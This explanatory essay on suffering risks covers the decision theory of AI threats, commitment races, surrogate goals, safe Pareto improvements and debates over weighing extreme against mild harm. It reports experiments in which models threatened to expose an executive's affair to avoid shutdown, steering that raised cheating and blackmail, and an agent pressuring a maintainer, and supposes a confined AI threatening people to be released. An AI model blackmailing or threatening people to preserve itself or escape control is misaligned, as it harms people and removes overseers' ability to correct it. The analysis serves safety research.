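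Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns that correspond to emotions such as desperation. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat or attempt blackmail in tests. These patterns therefore affect behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, but the paper does not claim that the model feels emotions.

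A researcher can multiply a pattern like this by two or by a thousand, but that does not show that an emotion can be intensified without limit. Models usually start producing nonsense when someone strengthens a pattern too much. Even before that point, there is no reason to assume that doubling the multiplier doubles the intensity of a feeling, or that the model feels anything.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might suffer beyond the human range, but this has not been tested. Nobody has built such a mind or altered a human brain so that it can suffer more intensely, and if someone did, there is currently no way to measure the result.

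## Whether a superintelligence would make such threats, and how to answer them

When a target gives in to a threat, the agent gets what it wants and has no further reason to hurt anyone. The suffering comes when the target refuses and the agent carries out the threat, even though doing so leaves it worse off and can no longer get it what it asked for. Whether a superintelligence would make such threats therefore depends on how often it expects targets to give in, and they have little reason to give in unless they believe it will carry out the threat.

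### When a threat pays

Let G be what the agent gains if the target yields, e the cost of carrying out the threat, and p the probability that the target yields. Suppose the agent has committed itself, so that it will certainly carry out the threat if the target refuses. It gains G with probability p and loses e with probability 1 − p, so the threat pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × e

Equivalently, p must exceed e / (G + e). If G is 100 and e is 10 (both made up), the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. An agent that made eleven such threats would break even if one target gave in and it had to carry out the other ten. So making threats can benefit the agent even if most of them end in suffering.

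The loss e includes any retaliation. A reputation for carrying out threats would offset some of this loss, because later targets would be more likely to yield.

The condition does not include the severity of the threatened suffering. Greater severity helps the agent only if it makes the target more likely to yield, and it may also increase what the agent loses by carrying out the threat. This table uses made-up numbers. G is always 100, and the agent loses twice as much by carrying out the severe threat as by carrying out the mild one.

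| Threat | Cost of carrying it out | Chance the target yields | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 20% | 12 |
| Severe, and it frightens the target | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Severe, but it hardly affects the target | 20 | 25% | 10 |
| Mild, against a target that never yields | 10 | 0% | −10 |
| Severe, against a target that never yields | 20 | 0% | −20 |

The agent gains nothing by making a threat more severe if it knows that the target will not respond to the extra severity. But an agent with complete power over digital minds might be able to add severity with almost no effort, so even a slight effect on the target could make it worthwhile.

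A target that compares only expected losses will respond to the severity of a threat. Suppose yielding would lose it 100 and the threatened harm would lose it 1,000. It should yield if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the agent will carry out the threat and that yielding would prevent this. If the harm were ten times as severe, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. Severity can therefore make up for a lack of credibility, and a Pascal's mugging is the extreme case of this. But people may find a more extreme threat harder to believe. If the chance they assign to it falls tenfold when the severity rises tenfold, the agent gains nothing by making the threat more severe.

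### Commitment and credibility

Threats often lack credibility. In the example above, once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would only lower the agent's payoff by 10, so an agent free to reconsider would not do it. A target that knew this would ignore the threat.

People sometimes overcome this problem by getting angry or by having a reputation to protect. An AI might have better ways. Kokotajlo points out in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that an AI might be able to commit itself to devastating retaliation just by altering its code, whereas few humans could make themselves devote a lifetime to revenge. An AI might also hand the decision to another program that must follow instructions outsiders can inspect.

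An AI whose code others could read would find it easy to prove a real commitment and hard to bluff. This probably applies mostly between AIs. A human would have little hope of checking a superintelligence's code, or of knowing that the code it showed was the code it was running. Its commitments might therefore be no more credible to a human than another person's would be.

### Why intelligent agents might still fight

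The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several s-risks in which agents deliberately cause suffering are among the largest in expectation. Conflict usually leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have, so one might expect intelligent agents to avoid it. The Center lists five reasons why they might not:

- They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, especially since each has an incentive to exaggerate its own.
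- They may have no way to bind themselves to an agreement.
- They may mistake an innocent action for a betrayal. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.
- They may already have made commitments that conflict.
- They may not want an agreement, or may want to hurt each other.

Only the last of these requires an AI with goals its developers did not intend. The others could lead to disaster between AIs even if each had the goals its own developers intended.

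In the payoff condition, misjudgement means getting p wrong. Suppose an agent believes a target has a 50 per cent chance of yielding, but the target will never yield. With G at 100 and e at 10, the agent expects to gain 45 but loses 10, and the victims suffer. Greater intelligence should make such mistakes less common. But the Center argues that even very intelligent agents may have too little evidence to predict one another, because each has reasons to hide how it would respond.

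The Center also studies how an AI might come to value harm for its own sake. Biologists have proposed that spite evolved because harming others can punish them, weaken a competitor, or show a willingness to bear costs in a dispute. Training AIs against one another might create similar pressures. If an AI enjoyed carrying out its threats, e would be negative, so its threats would be credible without any commitment. But it would also have a reason to hurt a target that had yielded, which would make yielding less attractive.

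These are reasons to think conflict is possible, but they don't show how likely it is. The Center assumes for the sake of discussion that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to worry about, and acknowledges that "some very smart people disagree". The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, has published a research agenda on conflict between AI systems. One reviewer of the agenda saw few plausible routes to an s-risk, because an AI without moral concern would seldom find human suffering useful, but considered conflict and threats the most plausible of those routes.

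### Whether hating suffering invites threats

Threatening to cause suffering works only on someone who cares about it. In a 2017 forum discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering. So someone who cared only about reducing suffering could not assume that our civilisation's survival would help, even though we may hate suffering more than most possible civilisations would.

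Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, thought it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce total suffering, since they might stop suffering that began elsewhere. He also thought it far too early to decide, because people would probably get the answer wrong until they knew much more about ethics and decision theory. He wanted to keep civilisation going until it could answer properly. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but not for someone firmly committed to caring only about suffering.

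Christiano's "almost all" depends on which kinds of suffering one counts. Earlier in the discussion, he said that only deliberately maximised suffering was worth worrying about, and that conflict was the one clear way such suffering might arise. If accidental suffering could also be vast, as Sotala and Gloor fear with suffering subroutines, much of the risk would exist even if no civilisation cared about suffering.

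Christiano had also guessed, tentatively, that mature civilisations that hate suffering reduce it overall. He thought immature ones probably create much of the incentive to make threats but have almost no influence, while sensible mature ones would add little to that incentive. A civilisation can hate suffering and still be known never to make concessions to prevent it. He considered making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion the best direct way he could think of to reduce s-risks, though less urgent than alignment.

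### Agents strong enough not to need threats

An agent that can take what it wants has little use for threats. If it could seize the 100 units by force and lose 5 in doing so, it would gain 95. With e still at 10, a threat that succeeded nine times out of ten would gain it only 89 on average. The threat would have to succeed more than about 95 per cent of the time to gain it more than force would.

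An AI might use threats to get what it cannot take by force. A weak AI may need someone to release it from confinement, and even a strong one may want another powerful agent to share its resources, keep a promise or stay out of a region of space. An AI is therefore most likely to threaten humans while it is too weak to overpower them, and other AIs when they are about as strong as it is.

A superintelligence with no rivals left, called a singleton, would have nobody to bargain with. One person in the 2017 discussion thought this made conflict an unlikely source of suffering, since a superintelligence would probably outgrow its competitors quickly. Another replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still have not united under one power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument depends on several powerful agents coexisting long enough to threaten each other.

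In a conflict of that kind, one AI could threaten people with suffering to extract something from another AI that cared about them. Those people could not protect themselves by refusing to give in, because nobody would be asking them for anything. Their safety would depend on how the AI that cared about them had learned to respond to threats.

### Threats and persuasion by present systems

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models managed email for a fictional company and discovered that an executive who was about to shut them down was having an affair. In one version, several leading models threatened to expose the affair in most runs. Carrying out the threat would have taken only an email, so by the payoff condition the threat could be worth making even if the executive was very unlikely to yield. The researchers had designed the situation to leave the models few other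 ways to avoid the shutdown, so the results do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had put pressure on a software maintainer outside such staged tests. None of these cases involved threats of suffering, apart from the distress that exposing an affair would cause.

A persuasive agent might not need to commit itself to a threat, because it could make an empty one look real. Hackenburg and colleagues found in a June 2026 preprint that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. In the earlier example, a target would yield once it saw a 10 per cent chance that the agent would carry out its threat. An AI that persuaded the target to raise its estimate from 2 per cent to 12 per cent would succeed without the means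 or the intention to hurt anyone. If the target refused, the AI would lose only some of its reputation.

### Refusing to give in

The most obvious answer to threats is never to yield. Then p is zero and the agent loses e on every threat it commits to, so an agent that knows this and cares about the loss will not make one. The target must also convince the agent that it will keep refusing when real suffering is at stake.

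A policy of refusing to yield to threats fails if the AI learns of it too late or doesn't believe the target will hold out. The AI might already have committed itself to carrying out the threat because it expected the target to yield. Refusing would then bring about suffering that yielding might have prevented. The policy can therefore be the best one to adopt beforehand and still lead to a terrible outcome in a particular case. It also offers no protection against an AI that wants the suffering for its own sake.

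A target could reduce this danger by yielding occasionally, but too rarely for the agent to gain from threats on average. With G at 100 and e at 10, an agent facing a target that yielded 8 per cent of the time would gain 8 and lose 9.2 per threat on average. But if the agent stood to gain 200, the same policy would give it an average net gain of 6.8 per threat. The target therefore has to know roughly what its cooperation is worth to the agent, which would be hard to estimate for a superintelligence with unfamiliar goals. Occasional yielding also would not deter an agent that committed itself before it knew the policy.

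Both policies require the target to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. A seller who says she will go elsewhere unless the buyer raises his offer is only bargaining, because she would have her own reasons to go elsewhere. She would be threatening him if she said she would burn down his shop, which she would have no reason to do except to pressure him. Many cases fall in between, and two agents that classify them differently may each believe that the other is the aggressor.

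### Rival commitments

Kokotajlo mainly worries that agents will rush to commit themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they will give in to anyone who has already made a credible commitment against them, so each wants to commit before the others do. As a group, they would do better if they first learned more about the world and each other, but any agent that waits risks having to submit to one that committed earlier.

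He gives the example of two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

A made-up example shows how these standards can clash. Suppose B can gain its maximum of 100 as long as A takes no more than 50, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by two. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100. A's maximum is also 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 67. If A has committed itself to fight unless it gets 67, and B unless it gets 100, no division will satisfy both, and they will go to war even though economists regard both standards as reasonable.

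In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI could commit itself more firmly and credibly than a human, that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against, and that an AI might not expect to meet anyone who would punish it for showing weakness. He also says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

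*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, is more optimistic ("ASI" means superintelligence). Its author first thought an AI could avoid being influenced by another's commitments by making its own before simulating the other. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could keep a slight conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

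Others have proposed a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can see what the others intend and withdraw. All sides would have to agree on the delay first, and any agent that expected to win the race would have little reason to accept it.

### Surrogate goals

While a refusal policy is meant to stop threats from being made, surrogate goals are meant to prevent suffering when threats are made and carried out. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals, so that anyone threatening it will target the meaningless one instead.

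Suppose Bob lets an AI run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice then loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead, because carrying out that threat would cost her the same and the AI would be just as likely to give in. If the AI refuses and she burns the money, Bob is not harmed.

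Suppose either threat has a 30 per cent chance of success, and Alice gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails and she carries it out (all made-up numbers, in the same units as before). She expects to gain 23 from either threat, so she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her a reason, Bob might make his AI slightly less willing to yield to the harmful threat, or pick a surrogate that she would lose slightly less by attacking. If she lost 9 instead of 10, she would expect to gain 23.7 from threatening the surrogate. But if the AI is less willing to yield, Alice may overlook the surrogate goal and carry out the original threat when the AI refuses.

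For this to work, Alice must believe that Bob's AI minds her burning the money as much as it would mind the advertisements. Most people could not convince anyone that they cared as much about a harmless event as about torture, so surrogate goals are mainly useful to AIs whose designs others can inspect. An AI that cared about people could have a surrogate goal even though those people probably could not.

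Alice must also be able to tell which threat would work better. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann treats private information as a key obstacle, because neither side may know how attractive the other finds the surrogate compared with the original target. An agent that wanted the suffering itself would not accept a substitute.

#### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A model succeeded if it gave in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

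Training the model on examples worked much better than simply explaining surrogate goals in the instructions. So did splitting the task into three steps: the model decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. These two methods worked about equally well, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects in other situations, including 1,216 scenarios in which someone's money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

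In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that people in the models' training text seldom make a threat without reason to think it will work. They had to add instructions to make the models respond more sensibly. An AI that yields to almost any threat would be easy to exploit, whether or not it had a surrogate goal.

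The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiment tested whether a model would treat the two threats alike, but not whether anyone making a threat would trust the model to do so.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, another computer scientist, generalised surrogate goals in 2022 into what they call safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the rules of a conflict that leaves nobody worse off however the parties would have behaved. The parties need to agree only that the new rules are better for both of them, not on what is fair or who would have won.

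*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, to concede, which always gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving is always better for them. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, so both drivers could gain if the second driver conceded and they shared the 8.

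They agree to play a symbolic game first. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding agreement determines what they do next. For instance, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 units.

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
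| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. No outcome is worse for either of them. If both write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash, whereas without the agreement they would certainly crash.

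The argument assumes that agents will behave the same way in two games with the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which relies on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, states this as a formal assumption. The assumption is reasonable for ideal agents that respond only to the relative sizes of payoffs. Real agents might dare more often when a crash looks less bad, and could then lose some or all of what they had gained.

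A similar problem arises before the agreement is made. Agents that expect it to soften any conflict may make greater demands from the start, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to agree.

Some versions work through what *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation. Each agent hands its decisions to a computer program. If the programs' usual choices would lead to an outcome that is needlessly bad for both sides, and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to a better one. Otherwise, each program sticks with its usual choice. For renegotiation to work, the programs must be able to respond to each other, and their proposals for the better outcome must match.

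An agreement may be possible even when the parties have no surplus to share. In another version of Chicken, the drivers lose 18 in total if they crash and gain 6 in total otherwise. They could agree never to crash and instead pay an outsider 24 whenever both write "dare", which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. They sell the right to this payment beforehand and split the price. If each writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the right is worth two thirds of a unit. This prevents the crash without changing the drivers' incentives, provided that they don't learn the price before they choose and the buyer has no influence over them.

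Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods, though not the sale to an outsider, on randomly generated two-player games. They used 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Agreements like the drivers', in which players first play a symbolic game and can also pay each other, offered improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Random games may not resemble real conflicts, and the tests assumed that players could make binding agreements and transfer payments without loss.

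There is often more than one possible improvement, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Payments tend to make agreement harder, because they create more ways to divide the gains. Two AIs could fail to agree and fall back into the conflict they were trying to avoid. That would leave them no worse off than before, but it would not help the victims.

If these agreements benefit everyone, we might expect intelligent AIs to find them without human help. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, thinks they probably will, but warns that AIs or the people supervising them might first make commitments that rule out such agreements. For example, a developer might take the seemingly sensible precaution of forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a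 surrogate goal.

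## How much more a severe harm should count than a mild or widespread one

People who agree on what a superintelligence would do to its victims could still disagree about how bad it would be compared with a milder harm to more people. Some might multiply intensity, subjective duration and number of victims. Pain ten times worse than any in history would then count the same as the worst human pain of the same duration in ten times as many victims, so unprecedented intensity would have no special importance. Other people think some suffering is so severe that no amount of mild suffering could be as bad.

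### Torture and dust specks

The best-known test of simply adding up harms is Yudkowsky's *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007). He asked readers whether they would prefer that one person be tortured for fifty years or that an enormous number of people each get a dust speck in the eye, barely noticed before they blink it away. The number of people is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower of more than seven trillion 3s. Yudkowsky called the answer obvious without giving it, but later defended choosing the torture.

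One reader used guessed quantities to compare torture with dust specks in a comment, *How bad is the torture option?* The comment assumes that a person has ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a dust speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion perceptions (the comment gives a tenth of this, apparently by mistake), so fifty years of torture would be as bad as about 8 × 10^15 dust specks. That many specks is a million times the world's population but a tiny fraction of Yudkowsky's number. If a single star could support 10^25 minds, a dust speck for each of them would be as bad as a billion such tortures.

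If a superintelligence made the torture a thousand times more intense, only a thousand times as many dust specks would be needed to outweigh it. The commenter thought some number would always be enough, because people do not perceive infinitely fast and the worst experience they can have is not infinitely bad.

Many people find this conclusion absurd. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that we shouldn't trust that reaction, because people are bad at imagining large numbers. For example, they will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. But people are probably bad at imagining extreme pain too, since few have felt it. If Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are right about how widely pain varies, most people underestimate how bad the torture is, as well as the dust specks.

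### Thresholds

The main alternative to simple addition is a lexical view, on which suffering past some threshold is worse than any number of milder harms. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words by their first letter before considering the second. Arrhenius (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this relation between goods. Applied to harms, one kind is strongly worse than another if any amount of it is worse than any amount of the other, and weakly worse if some amount of it, possibly a large one, is worse than any amount of the other.

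The implications for a superintelligence depend on the threshold at which suffering becomes incomparably bad. If human torturers already cause suffering past that threshold, an AI that caused worse suffering would be doing more of the same kind of harm, and one would still need a way to compare the two. If the threshold lay just above the worst human pain, a single victim of the AI would matter more than all the suffering in history, which would justify giving the AI's threats exceptional weight. But it would be a strange coincidence if the threshold were also the limit of what human brains can feel.

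A different sort of threshold applies when weighing suffering against happiness. The philosopher Simon Knutsson finds it plausible that some harms, including some forms of torture, are so bad that no amount of good could make up for them. Someone could believe this and still think that enough dust specks are worse than torture.

### The sequence argument

The usual argument against thresholds begins with one person in extreme pain. It seems worse for 100,000 times as many people to suffer very slightly milder pain. The same step can be repeated until each victim feels no more than a dust speck in the eye. If every step makes things worse, then dust specks in the eyes of that many people are worse than one person's extreme pain.

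If each step makes the pain 1 per cent milder, then on the commenter's figures it would take 1,311 steps to get from a moment of torture to a dust speck. By the last step, the number of victims would be 1 followed by 6,555 zeros, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe but far less than Yudkowsky's number.

As Bentham's Bulldog points out, the argument needs only two premises, that every step makes things worse and that "worse than" is transitive. It doesn't assume that harms add up. Transitivity means that if one harm is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third. Without it, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they would be back where they started and three pennies poorer, and they could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

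Someone who accepts transitivity but wants a threshold must reject one of the steps and say that, at some point, a pain is worse than any number of imperceptibly milder ones. Bentham's Bulldog makes this harder to accept by varying the duration too. The sequence starts with a ten-minute pain. Each step shortens the pain by a second and multiplies the victims by 100,000, until there is a vast number of one-second pains at the original intensity. The next step replaces each of these with a ten-minute pain that is imperceptibly milder. To block this sequence, one must hold either that no number of extra victims can make up for a single second's relief, or that a pain lasting 600 times as long is no worse if it is imperceptibly milder.

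A second argument, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, uses probability. Suppose you can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or take a one in N chance of sparing one person torture, where N is unimaginably large. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now suppose the same choice arises in N separate galaxies. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it should be better in all of them together. But taking the chance in every galaxy would spare one person torture on average, so enough stubbed toes are worse than one torture. A defender of thresholds could answer that a chance too small to matter in one galaxy might matter when N galaxies face it. The best choice in one galaxy would then depend on whether the others faced the same choice, even though the galaxies don't affect each other.

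### Replies to the sequence argument

One reply accepts that there is a sharp break. A commenter on the 2026 essay argued that the brain sorts signals into minor ones and emergencies, and that no number of minor signals can produce the state an emergency does, just as a trillion radio waves cannot knock an electron loose but one gamma ray can.

If there is nothing between milder pain and agony, the sequence cannot reach agony by small steps. The dol experiments found no such gap in heat pain. People could distinguish 21 steps, and they judged those up to 8 dols to be roughly equal in size. A gap might still exist in pain too severe to study in a laboratory. But the comparison with physics concerns what a signal does inside one brain, and it does not show how to weigh one person's agony against discomfort in a trillion others.

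The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that most ethical views already have a threshold between things that matter and things that don't. If displacing pebbles does not matter at all, no number of displaced pebbles is as bad as a toothache. Saying the same about dust specks would answer Yudkowsky's example, but not a version with headaches, which clearly matter.

Another reply tries to avoid a sharp break altogether. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a formal result to argue that extreme suffering could be worse than any amount of mild discomfort without a sudden jump in between. A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this could work:

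| Harm | Badness of one | Badness of many |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 20 | Rises without limit |
| Severe | 3 | Rises without limit |
| Mild | 1 | Approaches 10 but never reaches it |

One extreme harm is worse than any number of mild ones, even though enough harms of the next kind down can outweigh any single extreme or severe harm. Seven severe harms, with a total of 21, are worse than one extreme harm, and enough mild harms are worse than one severe harm. But four severe harms total 12, and no number of mild harms can match that. In Arrhenius's terms, this makes severe harms weakly worse than mild ones.

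The drawback of the cap is that each mild harm must matter less when there are more of them. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the badness of a speck in someone's eye should not depend on how many people in distant galaxies have one. But the example fails without the cap, because if every mild harm counted fully and five of them were worse than one severe harm, twenty mild harms would be worse than four severe ones. Some people favour a cap on badness for another reason, to avoid exploitation by anyone who threatens enough harm.

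A view can keep a threshold and still let every harm count independently of the others. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean* discusses views that give each life a list of numbers instead of a single one. For suffering, the first number might measure extreme pain and the second everything else, with the second used only to break ties. This ordering is transitive, but somewhere in the sequence a pain whose first number is above zero must be followed by one whose first number is zero, so the ordering still has a sharp break.

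The word "worse" may be too imprecise for the argument. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, considers logics in which a statement can be partly true. Suppose, for illustration, that each step in the sequence is 99.9 per cent true. Under one standard rule the shortfalls can add up, so after a thousand steps the conclusion might not be true at all. Knutsson finds that whether a sequence argument works in such a logic depends on which versions of its assumptions one adopts.

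Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) discuss a similar sequence from Derek Parfit, which leads from a population with excellent lives to a much larger one with lives barely worth living. They argue that some populations in the sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them. This relation is not transitive, just as each paint sample in a series can almost match the next even though the first is red and the last is blue. If some steps from torture towards dust specks are likewise only "almost worse", the dust specks need not be worse than the torture. Bentham's Bulldog thinks vagueness cannot help defend thresholds, because it cannot be vague whether a pain is infinitely bad. That objection is weaker against Hájek and Rabinowicz, whose argument works even if no pain in the sequence is infinitely bad.

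Finally, some people reject the idea of adding up harms across people. A commenter on *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* argued that a trillion dust specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events, and nobody feels their sum. But nobody feels the sum of a thousand tortures either, and almost everyone thinks a thousand tortures are worse than one. So people who make this objection have to explain why numbers matter when the harms are equally severe but not when they differ in severity.

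The sequence argument does not refute thresholds, but anyone who accepts a threshold must also accept at least one of three claims. Either there is a sharp break between nearly identical pains, or harms matter less when there are more of them, or the meaning of "worse" is somewhat imprecise. Simple addition avoids all three but implies that someone should choose fifty years of torture over a large enough number of dust specks.

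### Whether an s-risk could be a million times worse than extinction

The same disagreement affects how people compare a future full of suffering with one in which nobody exists. Sotala and Gloor imagine a simple calculus that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and nonexistence as 0. Classical utilitarians could then accept astronomical suffering in exchange for even more happiness, but not a future in which unhappy lives outnumbered happy ones over all of time. Someone who thinks that nothing can make up for torture might prefer extinction to both. Someone with a rights-based view might object to suffering that a mind could not escape, whatever the totals were.

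In the 2017 forum discussion where Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about civilisations that hate suffering, another participant suggested that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. If so, the participant asked, why shouldn't everyone work on s-risks?

Christiano replied that this compared the wrong quantities. He argued that the relevant figure is the expected badness of the s-risk divided by the expected badness of extinction, not the average of how many times worse the s-risk would be in each possible case.

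Suppose, for example, that a future of torture is equally likely to be 1,000 times as bad as extinction or a thousandth as bad. The average of the two ratios is about 500, so torture seems to be about 500 times as bad as extinction. But extinction is also equally likely to be 1,000 times as bad as torture or a thousandth as bad, so by the same reasoning it is about 500 times as bad as torture, which contradicts the first result.

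To compare expected values, one needs a unit that means the same thing in both cases. The result then depends on what stays fixed:

| Assumption | Expected badness of torture | Expected badness of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction always counts as 1 | About 500 | 1 |
| Torture always counts as 1 | 1 | About 500 |
| Whichever is less bad counts as 1 | 500.5 | 500.5 |

If the uncertainty is about facts, the facts can determine which row is right. For example, someone who knew how bad extinction was, but not how intense an AI could make its victims' pain, should use the first row. Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that uncertainty about ethics is different because two moral theories have no common unit.

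His example is Jim, who has a happy childhood and then dies of cancer at 23 after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian counts Jim's happiness as +10 and his suffering as −1. Another utilitarian thinks the suffering was ten times as important as the happiness. If the second utilitarian writes this as +10 and −100, and each theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right, Jim's life has an expected value of −40.5. If the second utilitarian instead writes it as +0.1 and −1, the expected value is +4.05, even though nothing about Jim or either theory has changed.

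Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has a faction and the factions bargain over how to use his resources. Others would use something people know directly, such as their own pain, as the fixed unit. But nobody has felt pain beyond the human range or experienced the loss of humanity's whole future, so it is unclear how much such a unit helps with s-risks.

Christiano accepted that anyone who thought s-risks were a million times worse than extinction should mainly work on them. He guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. If these rough guesses are right, an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on it to do more good than work on extinction risk.

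He also put the chance that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones at more than 25 per cent. This matters because extinction would prevent the good ones. Suppose the chance is 25 per cent, and that if good experiences can be produced that efficiently, humanity's survival would lead to a future as good as the s-risk is bad. Even if extinction did no other harm, it would on average be a quarter as bad as the s-risk. The s-risk would then be at most four times as bad as extinction, provided it was equally bad whether or not good experiences could be produced that efficiently. But if only one in a thousand surviving civilisations would create such a good future (a made-up figure), the limit would rise to 4,000 times.

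### Whether pleasure could match pain

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and its counterpart for pain, dolorium. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient. Even if evolution made pain stronger than pleasure, a designer maximizing either one would have no reason to treat them differently.

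If Shulman is right, a future needs only moderately more hedonium than dolorium for pleasure to exceed pain. He thinks weak benevolence, or even some agents' wish to enjoy themselves, might be enough to bring this about.

One reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states may also be more common and easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not copy the link. Participants in the 2017 discussion similarly worried that a life people would value highly needs many things at once, including freedom, company and variety, while severe pain alone is enough to ruin it. But one of them pointed out that something harder to design doesn't necessarily need more matter or energy once it has been designed.

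Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what one unit of each was. He also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The hardware that produced the most pleasure per unit of energy might produce a huge amount of mild pleasure, so equal efficiency would not show that pleasure can be as intense as the worst pain. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the cost of developing the hardware, which might be lower for pain.

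*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. If so, they can be compared, but one side could still extend further than the other. Temperature, for example, can fall only about 273 degrees Celsius below the freezing point of water but can rise millions of degrees above it.

An asymmetry would change how much pain a good future could contain. Suppose a civilisation spends all its resources on producing either pleasure or pain. The table shows the share spent on pain at which the two would cancel out:

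| How much the pain counts, compared with pleasure from the same resources | Share at which they cancel out |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as much | About 9% |
| 1,000 times as much | About 0.1% |
| No amount of pleasure can make up for it | None |

Pain could count for more than pleasure if it took fewer resources to produce, if it mattered more morally, or both. If the same resources could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, and each unit of pain mattered ten times as much, resources used to produce pain would count 100 times as much. Using about 1 per cent of all resources this way would then be enough to cancel out the pleasure produced by the rest.

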